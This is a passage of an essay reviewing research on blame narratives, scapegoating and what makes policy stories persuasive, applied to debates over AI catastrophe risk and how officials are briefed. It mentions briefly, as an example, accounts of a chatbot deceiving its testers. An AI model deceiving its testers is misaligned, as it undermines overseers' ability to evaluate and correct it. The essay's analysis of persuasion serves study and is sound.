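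With more than two groups, the false stories that survive all credit a group's exclusion rather than its presence. In the national-security example, only hawkish policy works, and the Left has two factions, both of which oppose it. A centrist party sometimes governs with one faction and says that security depends on keeping out the other, although all three favour the same dovish policy. At other times it governs alone and blames "the Left" as a whole, even though the two factions never govern together. When society splits into more groups with their own parties, there are more groups to blame, and governments adopt the effective policy less often.

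In this theoretical model, groups affect outcomes only through the policies they choose, so none can be incompetent or corrupt. But a real government may well do better without a particular group for those reasons. The model explains how accurate figures can sustain a false story about a rival, but it can't show how many stories about rivals are false.

### Evidence that blame works

Researchers in the Narrative Policy Framework measure Stone's types in texts. They call the claim that someone caused a harm on purpose the "intentional causal mechanism". *The Blame Game* (2014), by Shanahan, Adams and colleagues, examines how persuasive this claim is. To isolate its effect, an experimenter needs versions of a story that have the same villain and the same harm and differ only in the villain's purpose. Otherwise readers may be reacting to their dislike of the villain.

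Hameleers, Bos and de Vreese (2017), in *"They Did It"*, ran an experiment with a national sample of 721 people in the Netherlands, using populist messages about the national government and the European Union. Blaming them in emotional language affected both whom participants held responsible and their populist attitudes, most strongly among people with weaker attachments to a national or European identity. The participants were ordinary citizens and the messages were emotional, so the result may not hold for a minister who hears the same accusation in a sober briefing.

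In *Blameocracy*, Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2025) trained a language model to classify 4.2 million tweets that members of Congress posted between 2012 and 2023. They counted a tweet as blame if it linked a political actor's conduct to a bad outcome, and as credit if it linked it to a good one. Blame made up 16% of the tweets and credit 20%. Their combined share rose from about a fifth at the start of the period to nearly half at the end.

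To test whether blame raises donations, the researchers compared counties where Twitter had spread to different degrees for reasons largely unrelated to politics. They checked whether counties with more Twitter users gave more to a politician in months when that politician blamed more. When the share of blame in a politician's tweets rose by one standard deviation, revenue from donations under $1,000 rose by about 2.6% in a county with average Twitter use, compared with 0.5% for credit. Blame also increased the number of donors by about 1.6%, while credit had almost no effect.

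Bilotta and colleagues also used 92,211 survey responses from before the 2020 House elections. Support for a representative was one percentage point higher in the week after a day when the representative tweeted only blame. The gain disappeared within two weeks. Among people who got political news from social media, the gain was 1.4 points, which suggests that the tweets contributed to it. Credit had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

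Negative tweets that made no causal claim, such as insults, produced no comparable gain in donations or voting intentions. This is the study's most useful result for understanding stories, because it suggests that politicians gained by telling people who had caused what, not just by being rude. But the tweets were not randomly assigned, and blame may differ from insults in other ways. For instance, it may appear more often when there is real news.

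The gains did not depend on careful claims. When the researchers used AI to help check the economic tweets against standard economics, only about 10% of the causal claims held up as stated. Few were unsupported, but most needed a qualification that the tweet left out, and claims that assigned blame needed one more often than claims that assigned credit. Tweets have little room for qualifications, so the omissions may be due to the format as much as to the politicians.

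In *Scapegoating narratives in political economy*, the economist Adam Brzezinski models who wants such stories. Each story has a number ν between 0 and 1, which is the share of a person's fortunes that the story attributes to their own qualities. The rest is attributed to outside causes, including other people. A voter who earns 10 units less than average and accepts a story with ν = 1 must conclude that they are 10 units worse than average themselves. If they accept a story with ν = 0, they can think of themselves as average and attribute the whole shortfall to outsiders. People who are doing badly will therefore prefer ν = 0, people who are doing well will prefer ν = 1, and parties that compete for them will move to the two extremes.

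Brzezinski illustrated the idea by counting words in more than ten million speeches from Congress and the House of Commons. From 2001, Republicans used "illegal immigrant" and similar terms far more often than Democrats, and about ten times as often as either main British party. He calls the results indicative at best. The counts also include speakers who repeat an accusation to reject it. In an earlier talk, Brzezinski (2021) described sorting Commons speeches into those that blamed migrants and those that affirmed them, and reported that the pattern supported several of his predictions. Neither project was an experiment, so they can show which politicians blamed migrants but not whether anyone believed them.

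He also lists conditions in which scapegoating does well: little or doubtful data, a complicated truth, no penalty for being wrong, a large reward for escaping blame and strong group loyalties. The AI catastrophe claim meets the first two, since there is no record of such an outcome and experts disagree. The third applies less to ministers than to voters, because ministers have more reason to check what they believe, but the fourth applies more, because they have more to lose if the public blames the government.

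### Dislike, intent and the devil shift

Some experiments suggest that people can decide how much to blame someone before they decide what that person did or whether they meant it. In 1992 the psychologist Mark Alicke asked people to read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home. The driving was the same in both versions of the story, but readers were more likely to name the driver as the main cause when he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than when he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present.

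Later research extended this from causes to intentions. In three studies, participants blamed people more if they had a bad character or bad motives, and that blame led participants to judge the harm as more intentional. So a storyteller who makes an audience dislike a group may not need evidence that the group intended harm, because listeners will assume it did.

Other experiments suggest that people judge blame more fairly. Monroe and Malle (2019), in *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame*, told participants about a harmful act, recorded how much they blamed the person, and then gave them new information about the causes or the person's reasons. Participants adjusted their blame to match the strength of the new information. They lowered it for a good excuse about as readily as they raised it for an aggravating fact, even when they were busy with another mental task. In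 the last of the six experiments, however, participants showed biases when judging members of an out-group. The two lines of research may therefore conflict less than they seem to, because people can judge blame fairly in general but poorly when the accused is a political rival, as in the stories this section covers.

Opponents in a long dispute often come to see one another as more malicious and more powerful than they are. Paul Sabatier and his colleagues named this the devil shift in a 1987 study of land-use disputes around Lake Tahoe. The tendency to exaggerate opponents' malice fits the experiments on dislike, but people probably exaggerate their opponents' power because they remember defeats better than victories. An environmental group that lost one vote and won three may talk for years about the one the developers "bought", and the developers may remember the other three the same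 way.

The devil shift is hard to reverse once it has begun. A group that thinks its opponents are malicious will read an offer of compromise as a trick and refuse it, which gives the opponents a reason to think the group is malicious too. Scholars of policy narratives look for signs of the shift by comparing how often a group portrays its opponents as villains with how often it portrays itself as a hero. This comparison measures emphasis but can't establish exaggeration by itself, because a group that often portrays its opponents as villains may be describing them accurately. To show exaggeration, a researcher also needs independent evidence of what the opponents wanted and how often they got it.

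### What blame costs with officials

Blaming a group can win support from voters and donors without winning a majority in a committee. A politician who raises money this way can ignore everyone who is offended, but an advocate who wants a law often needs some of those people's votes.

Some officials belong to the accused group, which may be their own party. Others take its donations, represent its employees or depend on its experts. To accept the story, these officials have to accept that they helped cause the harm, or at least that they associated with people who did. Brzezinski notes that people prefer explanations that reflect well on themselves and those close to them. These officials can easily decide that the speaker is partisan and stop listening. They may then ignore the technical part of the case too, even if it is sound.

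Bilotta and colleagues found a similar division among donors. Ideologically extreme donors gave more in response to blame and less in response to credit, while moderate donors did the opposite. If undecided officials resemble moderate donors, blame will tend to put them off. That is a big assumption, because donors are not legislators, and an official can be undecided about one issue while holding extreme views on everything else.

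Blaming a rival group can also show loyalty to one's own. Brzezinski describes such an accusation as a convincing statement of membership because the accuser sacrifices good relations with the other group. More outlandish accusations show loyalty more convincingly. This may explain why some advocates keep making accusations that clearly hurt their standing with the other side. Their allies are also listening, and may see an advocate who speaks more gently to officials as a traitor.

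Speakers can make a story much easier for listeners to accept by choosing the inadvertent type from Stone's table instead of the intentional one. An official who voted for a bad law can accept that it had consequences nobody foresaw, and can then take some credit for repairing it. This version is honest only if the harm was inadvertent. Telling legislators in the 1990s that tobacco companies had made an innocent mistake would have won a friendlier reception, but it would have misled them.

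### Past harms and predicted harms

Blaming a group for a past harm requires different evidence from blaming it for a harm that has not happened yet. After a harm, investigators can check whether the group did what the accuser claims and trace what followed. They still have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but for a harm like lung cancer they can compare smokers with nonsmokers.

When a story blames a rival for a predicted harm, officials can't investigate the harm because it hasn't happened yet. Sometimes the act hasn't happened either, as when a politician says what an opponent would do in office. In other cases, only the harm is in the future. If the owner of a dam has skipped its inspections for five years, an official can confirm that today and can learn from other dams how often neglect leads to a collapse. Blaming the owner for the skipped inspections is justified now,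 whether or not the dam ever fails, but blaming the owner for deaths in the valley is a forecast. An accusation about AI extinction can also rest on things a company has already done, but there are no earlier extinctions from which to learn how often such conduct leads to one.

Blame for a predicted disaster is also hard to check against what happens. If the owner gives in and repairs the dam, it stays up, and the people who raised the alarm may seem to have been wrong. If the owner ignores them and the dam stays up anyway, they can say that it will fail later. An official can ask them in advance what signs they expect before a collapse, such as seepage at the base, and roughly when. If they can't name any, little that happens could count as evidence against their claim.

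Bilotta and colleagues counted acts that politicians had already taken, were taking or would take if they came to power. They report the gains for all three together, so their results for the congressional tweets don't show which kind of blame brings the largest gains.

### Telling justified blame from scapegoating

A rival-blaming story can be true. Health campaigners and tobacco companies were certainly rivals, and the campaigners were right about cigarettes. The accuser's hostility to the accused therefore doesn't settle much. An official can learn more by asking three things about the story:

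- What did the group do? The answer should be an act or a failure to act, rather than a description of what the group is like.
- How does that act produce the harm?
- What would change if the group stopped?

The last question resembles a rule that accident investigators use. In a US Air Force instruction that Ladkin reproduces, something counts as a cause if correcting, eliminating or avoiding it would prevent the accident or reduce the damage.

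Two stories about group R, drawn from the same ten periods, come out quite differently:

| Claim | Act | Mechanism | If the act stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies sold cigarettes that they knew to be harmful | Selling them despite the evidence | Smoke damages the lungs | Fewer people would fall ill |
| R keeps rejecting the policy that works | Rejecting it | Without the policy, good outcomes never happen | With the policy in place, the chance of success would rise from 0% to 80% |
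| Things go well when R is out of power | None named | None named | If nobody adopts the policy, the chance stays at 0% |

In 2022, some people were saying that food and petrol had been cheaper when Donald Trump was president. In an article that Eliaz and colleagues quote, the economist Paul Krugman asked what these people imagined Trump would be doing to keep prices low if he were still in office. Democrats who blamed corporate greed faced the same difficulty. Companies had presumably wanted high profits in 2019 too, so these Democrats needed to explain what companies had started doing since then, or what had newly allowed them to do it.

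Words like "greedy" often take the place of a causal claim. Besley, Brzezinski and Fazzio (2026), in *Economic policy narratives*, separate causal policy narratives from moral ones, though a single speech can contain both. "They are greedy" is a moral judgment, while "They cut the maintenance budget and the bridge fell down" is a causal claim that can be true whatever the managers' character. An official who hears attacks on the character of AI companies, safety campaigners or the Chinese government can ask each accuser what the group did and what harm that caused or would cause.

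A story that answers all three questions may still be false, since conspiracy theorists often describe acts and mechanisms in great detail, but the answers give the official something to check. A story without them may also be true, especially if it reached the official as a slogan or a tweet, so the sensible response is to ask for the missing answers. Answering the questions also doesn't establish intent. According to the textbook, Congress caused schools to neglect art and music, but it could have done so without any member wanting that result.

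The question about stopping can give the wrong answer when several groups are doing the same thing. Suppose that two factories each release enough poison to kill every fish in a river. Each owner can truthfully say that closing just one factory would save no fish, yet the factories are plainly killing them. In such cases an official has to ask what would happen if everyone stopped. If an owner says that the other factory would carry on, that is a good reason to regulate both factories together, not to leave both alone.

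## Which features of a story persuade

A story can persuade for reasons other than the blame it assigns. Campaigners and researchers usually recommend an absorbing plot, a named victim, a likeable hero with an achievable remedy, strong emotion and concrete detail. Almost all tests of these features used students or members of the public, often paid online survey respondents, so the results are only a rough guide to how a minister or a committee chair would react.

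Most good stories also combine several of these features, and only a few researchers have changed one feature while keeping the rest the same.

### What stories do on average

In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of dozens of earlier experiments that compared people who received a story with people who received no message. They expressed the average effect as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though the last average comes from only a handful of studies. (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, cite these averages but print the one for behaviour with a minus sign, apparently by mistake.)

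If half of the public would support a policy without hearing a story, and opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.17 would raise support to about 64%. That gain would be useful to a campaign, but a page of plain facts might have produced much of it too.

The figure is much smaller when stories are compared with other messages. Xu and colleagues report that a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages put the average advantage of stories over non-stories at r = 0.06. With an effect that size, if plain facts persuaded 50% of an audience, a story would persuade about 55%. Printed stories had no average advantage, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to use a story in a written briefing for an official.

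Effects also vary widely around the average. When Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken reanalysed the same health studies, they estimated that the effect of a new story could plausibly be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.24. In the example above, the story might persuade anywhere from 41% to 69% of the audience. A writer therefore can't be confident that a new story will persuade more people than plain text.

### Absorption in the story

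In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) defined "transportation", the experience of being lost in a story, as a mental process that combines attention, imagery and feelings. They suggested three ways it could change beliefs. Absorbed readers may be less inclined to argue with the story. The events may feel more like something they have lived through. They may also grow fond of the characters and give more weight to their views.

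In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 undergraduates read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall, then filled in a 15-item questionnaire about how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed half thought such violence was more common and were more willing to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom. Both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, although the second could be due to chance. Readers responded similarly whether the researchers labelled the account as journalism or fiction. One murder is poor evidence about psychiatric patients in general, so an absorbing story can still teach readers something false.

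Readers who are easily absorbed might also differ from others in some way that explains their answers. Green and Brock found some evidence against this. In a separate study of 50 people, beliefs measured weeks earlier did not predict who became absorbed. In a later experiment with 258 participants, readers given instructions that reduced absorption agreed less with the story's implications. This evidence is stronger because the experimenters controlled absorption, but the distracting instructions may also have made the story harder to follow.

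Across many studies, absorption in a story correlates with agreement with its message at about r = 0.32. This correlation doesn't show how to write an absorbing story, and Green and Appel (2024) describe influences on absorption that the writer can't control, such as the reader's personality and surroundings.

Xu and colleagues gave the same two messages to different groups and found that a story is not always more absorbing than a plain argument. One message was a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare, and the other made a similar case for childcare policies in 521 words without characters or a plot. Among 1,747 Americans in 2019, the story was slightly less absorbing than the plain version (5.07 against 5.21 on a seven-point scale), and readers argued with it more. It still increased support among people who had opposed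 the policies. Among 500 users of Prolific, an online survey platform, the story was more absorbing (5.30 against 4.95), and readers argued with both versions about equally. A third group, made up of state legislators, responded worse than either of the others.

The Prolific users took part in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many childcare centres, so they may have had more reason to care about Alisha and Jason. Even so, the 2019 sample shows that a story can persuade some people without absorbing them any more than plain text does.

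### A named victim

Crow and Jones advise policy advocates to portray a single person as the victim where possible, and to use statistics only as support. They cite a 2007 paper by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic on the identifiable victim effect. The idea is that people can picture and sympathise with one person but not with millions.

In one of the 2007 experiments, students who had just earned five dollars could give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about hunger in Africa and $1.43 for those who read both. Adding the statistics seemed to cancel most of the effect of Rokia's story, which is a reason to doubt the advice to support stories with statistics.

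Later researchers found a much smaller effect, or none. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley put the average effect at r = 0.05, and it was strongest for appeals with a photograph of one poor child. In 2018, Sol Hart and colleagues found no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the 2007 work with about 1,000 Americans and found no effect, which they reported in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023).

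All this research concerns small gifts to charity. A legislator deciding on a law spends other people's money and has to defend the decision later, so even a strong effect on donations might not carry over. Advocates of the AI catastrophe claim can't name anyone a superintelligence has killed, so Sanders had to present humanity in general as the victim. On this evidence, lacking a named victim is a small handicap for them.

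### A hero and an achievable remedy

Crow and Jones report that people agree more with a policy narrative when they like its hero. They recommend that narrators emphasise what the hero does and play down the opposition, and they warn that villains have had inconsistent effects. The finding about heroes is hard to interpret because experimenters can't control which readers will like the hero they choose. A reader who already favours a carbon tax will probably like a hero who proposes one.

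An achievable remedy should also help, because people are more willing to act when they think action can succeed. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) tested a story built around this idea on about 5,900 Americans who believed that humans cause climate change but didn't know of the government's recent progress on it. Two thirds watched a factual video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, and half of those then watched a five-minute cartoon.

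The cartoon is about a young woman called Annie, whose dog Gilbert dies in a heatwave. An elderly man organising a climate march persuades her that citizens can demand change. She recruits thousands of marchers and speaks on national television, and the government eventually passes a climate bill. Page and colleagues wrote the script and had the film made for about $11,000.

The facts about the law strengthened people's belief that government responds to citizens, but only by 0.07 standard deviations. The cartoon strengthened it by a further 0.5. If half of an audience already held this belief, an effect of 0.07 would raise the share to about 53%, and an effect of 0.5 would raise it to about 70%. When Page and colleagues surveyed participants again one to four days later, in what looked like an unrelated study, the cartoon's effect on similar questions was 0.2 standard deviations.

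The cartoon also affected what people did. Out of a bonus they might win, they gave 19% more to groups that lobby for climate policy. The share who clicked through to a map of upcoming climate marches rose from about 8% to 12%. But the cartoon had no detectable effect on whether they took steps to email Congress. People seem to have picked up Annie's particular remedy more than a general readiness to act.

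Several things make 0.07 against 0.5 a less dramatic contrast than it looks:

- The cartoon is about citizens changing what a government does, which is exactly the belief that Page and colleagues measured. The factual video mentions years of advocacy, but it is mostly about emissions. A factual video about successful protest movements would have been a fairer rival.
- The effect was much smaller when participants had to give numbers. They estimated how likely Congress would be to pass a climate bill if 2% of Americans contacted their representatives, and again if 10% did. The cartoon widened the gap between those two estimates by only 0.9 percentage points, about a tenth.
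- Everyone in the study already accepted the cause of the problem, and only 9% were Republicans.

The cartoon also had a victim, a hero, a remedy, music and animation, and Page and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of these features. Their study is good evidence that a cheap, openly fictional story can change a political belief among sympathetic people, but weak evidence that any one feature caused the change.

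The good news about the law also reduced people's desire for further government action by 0.11 standard deviations, while the cartoon increased it by 0.16. An advocate who tells officials that a recent safety law was a great success may similarly leave them thinking that no more action is needed.

### Emotion

Emotion is supposed to persuade by making a problem feel urgent and giving people the energy to respond. Page and colleagues asked participants to list what they were feeling after the videos. The cartoon made them more motivated (by 0.6 standard deviations) and more hopeful or strong (by 0.5). It also made them sadder and angrier, but less anxious. The factual video made people happier and more peaceful, and in the control group, people with those feelings were either as likely to act as others or less likely. So it matters which emotions a story produces, because some may lead people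 to relax.

The cartoon's effect on action shrank considerably when Page and colleagues statistically controlled for motivation and beliefs about government. This suggests that the cartoon worked partly by motivating people. But the researchers didn't randomly assign motivation, so people may have reported feeling more motivated because the cartoon had already convinced them.

Fear is the emotion most relevant to catastrophe. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 248 samples, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the threat. Many of these messages concerned health, where an individual can act on the warning, for example by throwing away cigarettes. A single legislator has no simple remedy for superintelligence,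 which may be why one parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask for one.

### Concrete detail

Details might make a story easier to remember. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) tested this by asking people to guess how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. Participants saw either a statistic, such as 4 of 13 selected reviews being positive, or a single review with a description of the experience behind it. In one description, Justin visits a restaurant where the fish looks stale and the waiter is rude. Participants guessed immediately and again a day later.

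The economists' 2023 summary gives the results for 984 people:

| | Average shift in the guess, immediately | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | about 20 percentage points | about 5 |
| Story | about 18 percentage points | about 12 |

In the published version, a statistic's effect fades by 73% in a day and a story's by 32%. The statistic was slightly more persuasive at first, but people forgot it. In an earlier version, from 2022, participants failed to recall the information in 73% of cases for statistics and 39% for stories. When they recalled it correctly, stories had almost no advantage.

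Graeber and colleagues think stories stay in memory because their distinctive details make them harder to confuse with other things people have heard. Further experiments supported this explanation. A statistic's effect lasted longer when people were asked to imagine a typical review as they saw it, and stories lost much of their advantage when they resembled one another. An official who hears one account of a chatbot deceiving its testers may therefore remember it for some time, but could confuse the fifth such account in a month with the others.

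The researchers conclude that statistics work best just before a decision, and stories work better when the decision comes later. This is bad for accuracy, because one diner's review tells you less than a sample of 13 but had the larger effect on people's beliefs after a day. Someone who hears an anecdote and a survey in the same briefing could remember only the anecdote by the next morning.

Detail might also persuade by giving people something to picture. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) came close to varying detail alone. Their 1,500 online participants each guessed what share of analysts rated each of four imaginary companies positively, starting from 50%. For each company, they saw one analyst's verdict. Two verdicts came alone, and two came with a paragraph of explanation, such as praise for the company's leaders. The experimenters then told each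 participant that one verdict of each kind was really about a different company, so the right guess in those two cases was 50% again.

People's guesses remained 1.3 percentage points away from 50% after a bare verdict and 4.2 points away after a verdict with the explanation. So the explanation still influenced people who knew it was irrelevant. When participants in a further experiment described the company aloud, their tone of voice also matched the discarded verdict about twice as strongly if that verdict had come with an explanation.

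Musolff and colleagues then replaced the praise or criticism with neutral description for another 750 people. The neutral paragraph added only 0.9 points, which could be chance, and they conclude that the earlier effect came from the positive or negative tone. That may be right, but the written paragraph with praise or criticism added 2.4 points, and the difference between the two results could also be chance. These "stories" also had no plot or victim, so they resemble testimonials more than policy narratives.

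The explanation added 3.5 points when the verdict was delivered by video and 2.4 points when it was delivered in text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Present, empathetic, and persuaded*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found that more immersive ways of presenting a story had a small positive effect on persuasion. An advocate who can only send a letter is therefore probably only slightly less persuasive than one who can send a video.

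Some details make a case weaker. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, asked people to work out which of two suspects was responsible for a series of thefts in a small town. In each round, there was a 45% chance of a clue against the real thief, a 30% chance of a clue against the other suspect, and a 25% chance of a clue that favoured neither. Participants knew these odds. After two clues against the same suspect, the probability that he is guilty is:

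0.45² / (0.45² + 0.30²) = 0.69

Clues about neither suspect pulled people's estimates of a suspect's guilt back towards 50%, as if some of the earlier evidence had disappeared. Such clues should have left the estimates unchanged. The effect went away when Albertazzi and colleagues kept the same thefts and suspects but replaced these clues with a message that there was no new information.

The two experiments are consistent if details that favour one side move people towards that side, while uninformative details weaken the effect of earlier evidence. Someone with strong evidence should therefore be careful about adding descriptive details.

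In *Strategic Storytelling* (2020), Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker describe an experiment in which people read that an imaginary phone could survive a fall of either 3 feet or 30 feet. Some of them read this as part of a story. The story made the weak fact (3 feet) more persuasive but the strong fact (30 feet) less persuasive. Krause and Rucker suggest that people think less carefully about facts inside a story, which helps a poor argument and harms a good one.

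If this holds for AI policy, the side with weaker evidence has more to gain from storytelling. An official who has just heard a good story could ask for the same facts as a list.

### Why general rules often fail

Political campaigns have tested far more messages than academics have. Luke Hewitt, David Broockman and colleagues (2024) obtained a complete archive of 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The archive included the kind of disappointing results that are often missing from academic journals. Some advertisements worked better than others, but common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited use in predicting which. Features associated with success in one context were often not associated with it in another.

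Features may still have an effect, because the campaigns didn't add or remove them at random, and a named victim might help one advertisement and spoil another for reasons nobody recorded. A campaigner who has learned that "stories need a hero" should therefore still test the story on people like its intended audience. That is hard with national legislators, who are few and short of time.

The ratings below apply to the public and to students.

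| Feature | How it is supposed to work | Strength of evidence | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Readers argue less, and the events feel like experience | Moderate: absorbed readers agree more, and reducing absorption reduces agreement | The same story absorbed one sample more than plain text did and another less |
| Named victim | One person is easier to picture and pity than millions | Weak: average r = 0.05, for donations | A replication with about 1,000 people found nothing |
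| Liked hero | Readers side with someone they like | Weak: people may like heroes they already agree with | No clean test of liking |
| Achievable remedy | People act when they think action can succeed | Moderate: a story about a successful march raised belief in citizens' influence by 0.5 standard deviations, and frightening messages work better with a remedy | No detectable effect on emailing Congress; the march story had many other features |
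| Emotion | Feeling makes a problem urgent | Moderate for fear (0.29 standard deviations), less certain for other emotions | Contentment went with no more action, or with less |
| Detail, for memory | Distinctive information is easier to recall | Strong over one day: stories lost 32% of their effect and statistics 73% | Similar stories blur together |
| Detail, for persuasion | Listeners picture the events | Moderate but small: about 3 percentage points | Neutral detail added little, irrelevant detail weakened earlier evidence, and stories weakened strong facts |

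## What weakens a persuasive story

Someone who wants to weaken a causal story can deny it, offer another cause, tell a rival story or warn people before they hear it. They can also wait for its predictions to fail. Researchers have tested all of these, again mostly on students and online volunteers.

### Denying a cause and replacing it

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the continued influence effect*, gave people a report of a warehouse fire, one message at a time. An early message implied that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later one said the closet had been empty. When then asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions, readers still mentioned the gas cylinders, even when they remembered the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

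After the correction, readers still relied on the false information if it explained the fire, but not if it was mentioned only in passing. They relied on it less when the correction included another plausible cause, such as arson. The usual interpretation is that people prefer a wrong explanation to none.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the fire story in four online experiments with 476 people in total. A bare correction clearly reduced mentions of the paint and cylinders in only two of the four. Two of the experiments also tested a correction that blamed arson, which reduced mentions both times. But these groups had only 20 to 25 people each, so it's uncertain how much better the arson correction was than the bare one.

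Another of their results doesn't fit the usual interpretation. Some participants first read about the paint and cylinders in the correction itself, so they never had a chance to build the wrong explanation. They still mentioned them about as often as people who had read the original claim and its correction. Some people may search their memory for a possible cause and forget that someone ruled it out. A politician who repeats an accusation to deny it could therefore plant it in the minds of people who had never heard it.

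Corrections also have modest effects on beliefs that people held before the experiment. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis covering almost 28,000 people, reports an average reduction of 0.16 standard deviations. If half of an audience believed a conspiracy theory, this would lower the share to about 44%. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, checking specific claims worked better than encouraging general scepticism, and offering alternative explanations could also help. Some interventions seemed to strengthen the beliefs.

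The senior Democrat who told Solender that Coxon was wrong denied the warning without offering another explanation for it. The Republicans who questioned the companies' motives did offer one, since a wish for publicity would explain the warnings even if there were no danger. Their explanation will probably stay with officials longer. Safety advocates face the same problem when they only deny that regulation would give China the lead. They would do better to say what the lead depends on, if they have evidence for it.

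A replacement story doesn't have to be true to work. The experimenters invented both the arson and the gas cylinders, and a false replacement could presumably displace a true story too.

The fire experiments may also apply poorly to predictions. A fire that has happened must have a cause, so a bare denial leaves people without an explanation, whereas an extinction that hasn't happened doesn't need one. Officials have more need of another explanation for things they can already see, such as a chatbot that deceived its testers or an employee who resigned in alarm.

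### Hearing both sides

Opponents in a political debate often stress different aspects of an issue rather than dispute each other's facts. "Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies", published in 2007 by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, reports two experiments on this kind of competition. One concerned a proposal to limit urban growth and the other an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Beforehand, Chong and Druckman had other people rate how persuasive various arguments were. For urban growth, the strong arguments were that limits would preserve open space and that they would make housing more expensive. One weak argument was that voters didn't know enough to decide such matters.

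A strong argument heard alone moved opinion, but a weak one had little effect. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, leaving opinions close to those of people who had heard neither. When a strong argument opposed a weak one, the strong one had more influence, even if participants heard the weak one twice. The weak argument sometimes backfired, pushing people further towards the other side.

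This agrees with Charles and Kendall's finding that people who hear two causal stories settle somewhere between them. It also suggests that adding poor arguments to a good one may weaken an advocate's case. But "strong" here means only that people found the argument persuasive. A false claim about a frightening enemy could be strong in this sense, so competition doesn't guarantee that the side with better evidence wins.

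In a 2010 follow-up, Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the first had faded, but those who had thought carefully about the first tended to stick with it. If officials respond the same way, an inattentive one may side with whoever visits last before the vote, while a staff member who studied the issue early may be hard to sway.

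### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means showing people a weak example of a misleading technique and explaining what is wrong with it before someone uses it to mislead them. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, reports that inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in real information by 0.20.

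Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people better judges of what is true. Suppose someone reads 100 false headlines and 100 true ones, and calls 60 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones false. After training, they call 70 of the false ones and 30 of the true ones false. They catch more misinformation but still make 60 mistakes in total, because they have only become more suspicious of all headlines. Someone who had become more discerning might catch 70 false headlines and still reject only 20 true ones.

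Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, recounts a dispute over whether inoculation makes people better at discerning misinformation or just more suspicious. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier inoculation experiments and found greater suspicion without better discernment. Independent researchers found the same with new data a year later. Advocates of inoculation responded with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found better discernment with no general increase in suspicion.

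*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 people, reached the opposite conclusion, and the question remains open. The preprint grouped inoculation with media-literacy lessons and other training, so its result isn't purely about inoculation. Stafford points out that all 33 of Simchon and colleagues' experiments came from their own extended research group. If those experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them wouldn't fix it.

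In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined ratings from 194,438 people and found them better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Training that only made people more suspicious would worsen the more common mistake of doubting true news.

In a recent field test, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, researchers showed British Instagram users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation and later asked some of them about one invented headline. About 60% of those who had watched at least half of the video spotted the manipulation, compared with 38% of a control group, and the gap was similar five months later. The result doesn't settle the dispute, because only about 1% of users answered and the assignment to groups wasn't fully random. The only headline was also a manipulative one, so someone who had learned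 to see manipulation everywhere would have passed too.

Anyone briefing an official on AI can use the same method. A campaigner might say, "The industry will tell you that any rule means China wins." A lobbyist might say, "They will try to scare you with extinction." Either warning would prepare the official to resist the other side's message, whether or not that message is true. Fear is an especially poor sign of deception, since an accurate warning about a deadly danger should also be frightening.

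### False alarms

Warnings can become less persuasive when the predicted harm doesn't happen. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 38 of the computer's 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms in one version, nine more than in another. Participants with the extra false alarms were less likely to follow the advice, though the effect was moderate.

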